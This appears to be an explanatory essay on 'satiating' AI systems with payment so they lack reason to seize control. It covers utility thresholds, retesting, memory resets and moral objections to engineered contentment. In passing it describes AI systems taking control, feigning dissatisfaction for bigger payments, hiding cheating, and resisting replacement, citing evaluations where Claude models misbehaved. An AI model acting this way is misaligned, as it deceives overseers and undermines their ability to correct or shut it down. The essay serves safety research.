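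Forethought points out that the weaker system could be the same one earlier in its training. Developers could pay it to reveal any unintended goals and to help make later systems safe. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that satisfied systems would rebel only once it was too late to stop them, so people would lose the warning that an early, failed rebellion provides. The reply was that a system paid to produce convincing evidence of its own bad intentions would provide much the same warning without the damage.

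Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, questions whether safety has to depend on a system's long-term goals. He proposes that developers focus on motives that apply to actions, such as a refusal to deceive them or escape their control. For example, a person who always wants more money may still refuse to steal it. Carlsmith concedes that a system with some long-term goals might search for a harmful strategy that those motives don't rule out.

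These replies depend on people knowing when the limited period is over. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models agreements between people and increasingly independent AI systems. In the model, moving from one agreement to the next is difficult because the AI's growing power makes commitments harder to rely on, and because people may not know how capable the AI has become.

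Adaptation would shorten the time it takes to reach the threshold. Suppose a system's chance of taking control starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points a year. With U at 0.99 and trust at 0.95, it would reach the threshold after 8.4 years. If training had lowered U to 0.6 at the start, it would take 4.7 years, and at 0.2 it would take less than a year. Developers who had measured U only before the training would still expect more than eight years.

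### Keeping the payment sufficient

Mallen's own remedy is to test again, during or after training, which rewards satisfy the system. If a system that once wanted high scores now prefers praise, the test should reveal the change. If nothing easy to provide satisfied the system any longer, the test would not solve the problem, but the developers would at least know about it.

Paying more than the minimum leaves room for error. The necessary payment rises in proportion as risk aversion falls, so developers who paid 1,000 times the minimum could tolerate a thousandfold fall in risk aversion. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one in Forethought's $394 example would need about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be a good price for the work of a superintelligence. However, larger payments would be counterproductive if they themselves raised the target.

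Regular retesting can also encourage a system to appear dissatisfied. It may refuse a payment that would have satisfied it if it expects refusal to bring a larger one next month. A system that cares only about its current task has no reason to do this, which is another advantage of satisfying wants limited to the current task, as Mallen recommends.

Payment by lottery would be more resistant to adaptation. It always gives the system at least a 99% chance of the best prize on offer, so U stays at 0.99 or above even if the system comes to value that prize far more than anything below it. The system would become dangerous only if it started to want something the developers were not offering.

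A fixed target is another possible defence. The invented documents about PRISM-4 describe a scale that ends at 1 and a system that gains nothing from a score of 1.5. With Forethought's curve, u = 1 − e^(−0.01w), growing richer doesn't change how the system chooses between gambles. If it holds w and stands to gain x, its utility falls short of the maximum by

e^(−0.01(w + x)) = e^(−0.01w) × e^(−0.01x).

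The first factor is the same for every option, so the system ranks the options as it would if it had nothing. This assumes it keeps w whatever happens. If it would also lose w in a failed rebellion, it has more reason to be careful. Forethought adds that a system with this curve isn't open to a series of trades that would be certain to lose it money, so it would have no obvious reason to abandon its preferences on reflection. Training could still change them.

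A system whose target stays fixed may still choose a dangerous way to reach it. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a system content with a certain amount might turn itself into one that pursues as much as possible, if that were the easiest way to get that amount. This objection is less serious when developers give the system the amount it needs, because it then has no difficult problem to solve, but it becomes serious again if they stop.

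Clearing a system's context and memories would not undo its training for effort. Restoring its earlier weights would, but it would also remove the extra effort. Resets may also weaken trust, since a system that can't remember past payments has less reason to expect the next one. With U at 0.99 and trust at 0.6, the threshold is 59%, the same as with U at 0.6 and trust at 0.99. Developers would do better to delete most of the memory but keep a payment record that the system can verify.

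Developers could also limit further training and accept a somewhat lazy system. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers the more general idea of stopping updates to an AI's desires at some point, so that they don't come to match a flawed reward too closely. If developers stop too early, the system keeps whatever mistaken desires it has then. To apply this idea to satiation, they could repeat the payment test on each saved version of the system and release the last one that passed. Mallen is unsure how much usefulness developers should give up for this, and expects them to be tempted to withhold payments instead.

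Some training methods may carry less risk. Developers could teach the satisfied system to copy the work it produces when it is unsatisfied, which would not require it to want a bonus, but Mallen warns that the system might learn to ignore the deal altogether. If the system works mainly because it wants to help, developers could drop the bonus, and the system would then have no reason to think about how they would grade its work.

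Finally, developers could favour wants that an activity satisfies. A system that needs 10 credits a day has a reason to store 1,000, but one that enjoys checking proofs can't store the checking. Its ordinary work would provide what it wanted, even if the want returned every day, as the needs of some simulated agents do. But an agent like Gershman's, which seeks surprise, would tire of proofs once it had mastered them. A system devoted to its work might also resist being replaced. Mallen cites evaluations in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Developers would need to be able to stop the work while leaving the system something it would lose by misbehaving.

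### Learning to want less

Restriction might make a system easier to satisfy instead. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to describe adaptive preferences, which change to fit what a person can get. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought this change happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

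Training could have a similar effect on an AI system. A model that lost reward whenever it asked for more computing power might stop wanting it, or it might keep wanting it but stop asking, as Cotra's Alex learned to hide its cheating. In either case, the model would say that it was content. Developers could learn more by making extra computing power easily available, although a model that suspected a test might not take it. Even a sincere change might reverse, as the fox might want the grapes again if it could reach them, once the restriction was gone.

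People often adapt only partly to restriction, as did the Swiss who had once been much better off and people who became disabled. An AI system need not follow the same pattern, but developers shouldn't assume that it will stop wanting whatever they withhold.

Contentment produced by restriction also raises a moral objection. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that people can get used to deprivation and lower their hopes. Someone who has been poor all her life may say she is satisfied, and a government that looked only at satisfaction would see no reason to help her. Elster objects that people don't choose such preferences freely. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, replies that many of them are rational and worth acting on. For example, a dancer who can no longer perform after an injury may reasonably come to prefer teaching.

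For AI systems, the objection matters if they have interests that count morally. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that people should generally not design AI systems with a moral standing similar to a human's to be safe and aligned. The paper opens with Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who ends up in a junkyard, serenely contemplating her years of service to a girl. Unlike the fox, Klara had no earlier wish to give up, because her makers designed her to be devoted. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

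Satiation is less open to this objection than training a system to want little, because developers try to find out what the system wants and then provide it. Mallen gives a possible moral duty to AI systems as one reason for the proposal. A built-in desire for scores is harder to defend, since developers would choose it for their own convenience. Training a satisfied system to work harder could be worse still. If the system had interests and what it received had met them, developers would be making it dissatisfied to get more work out of it.
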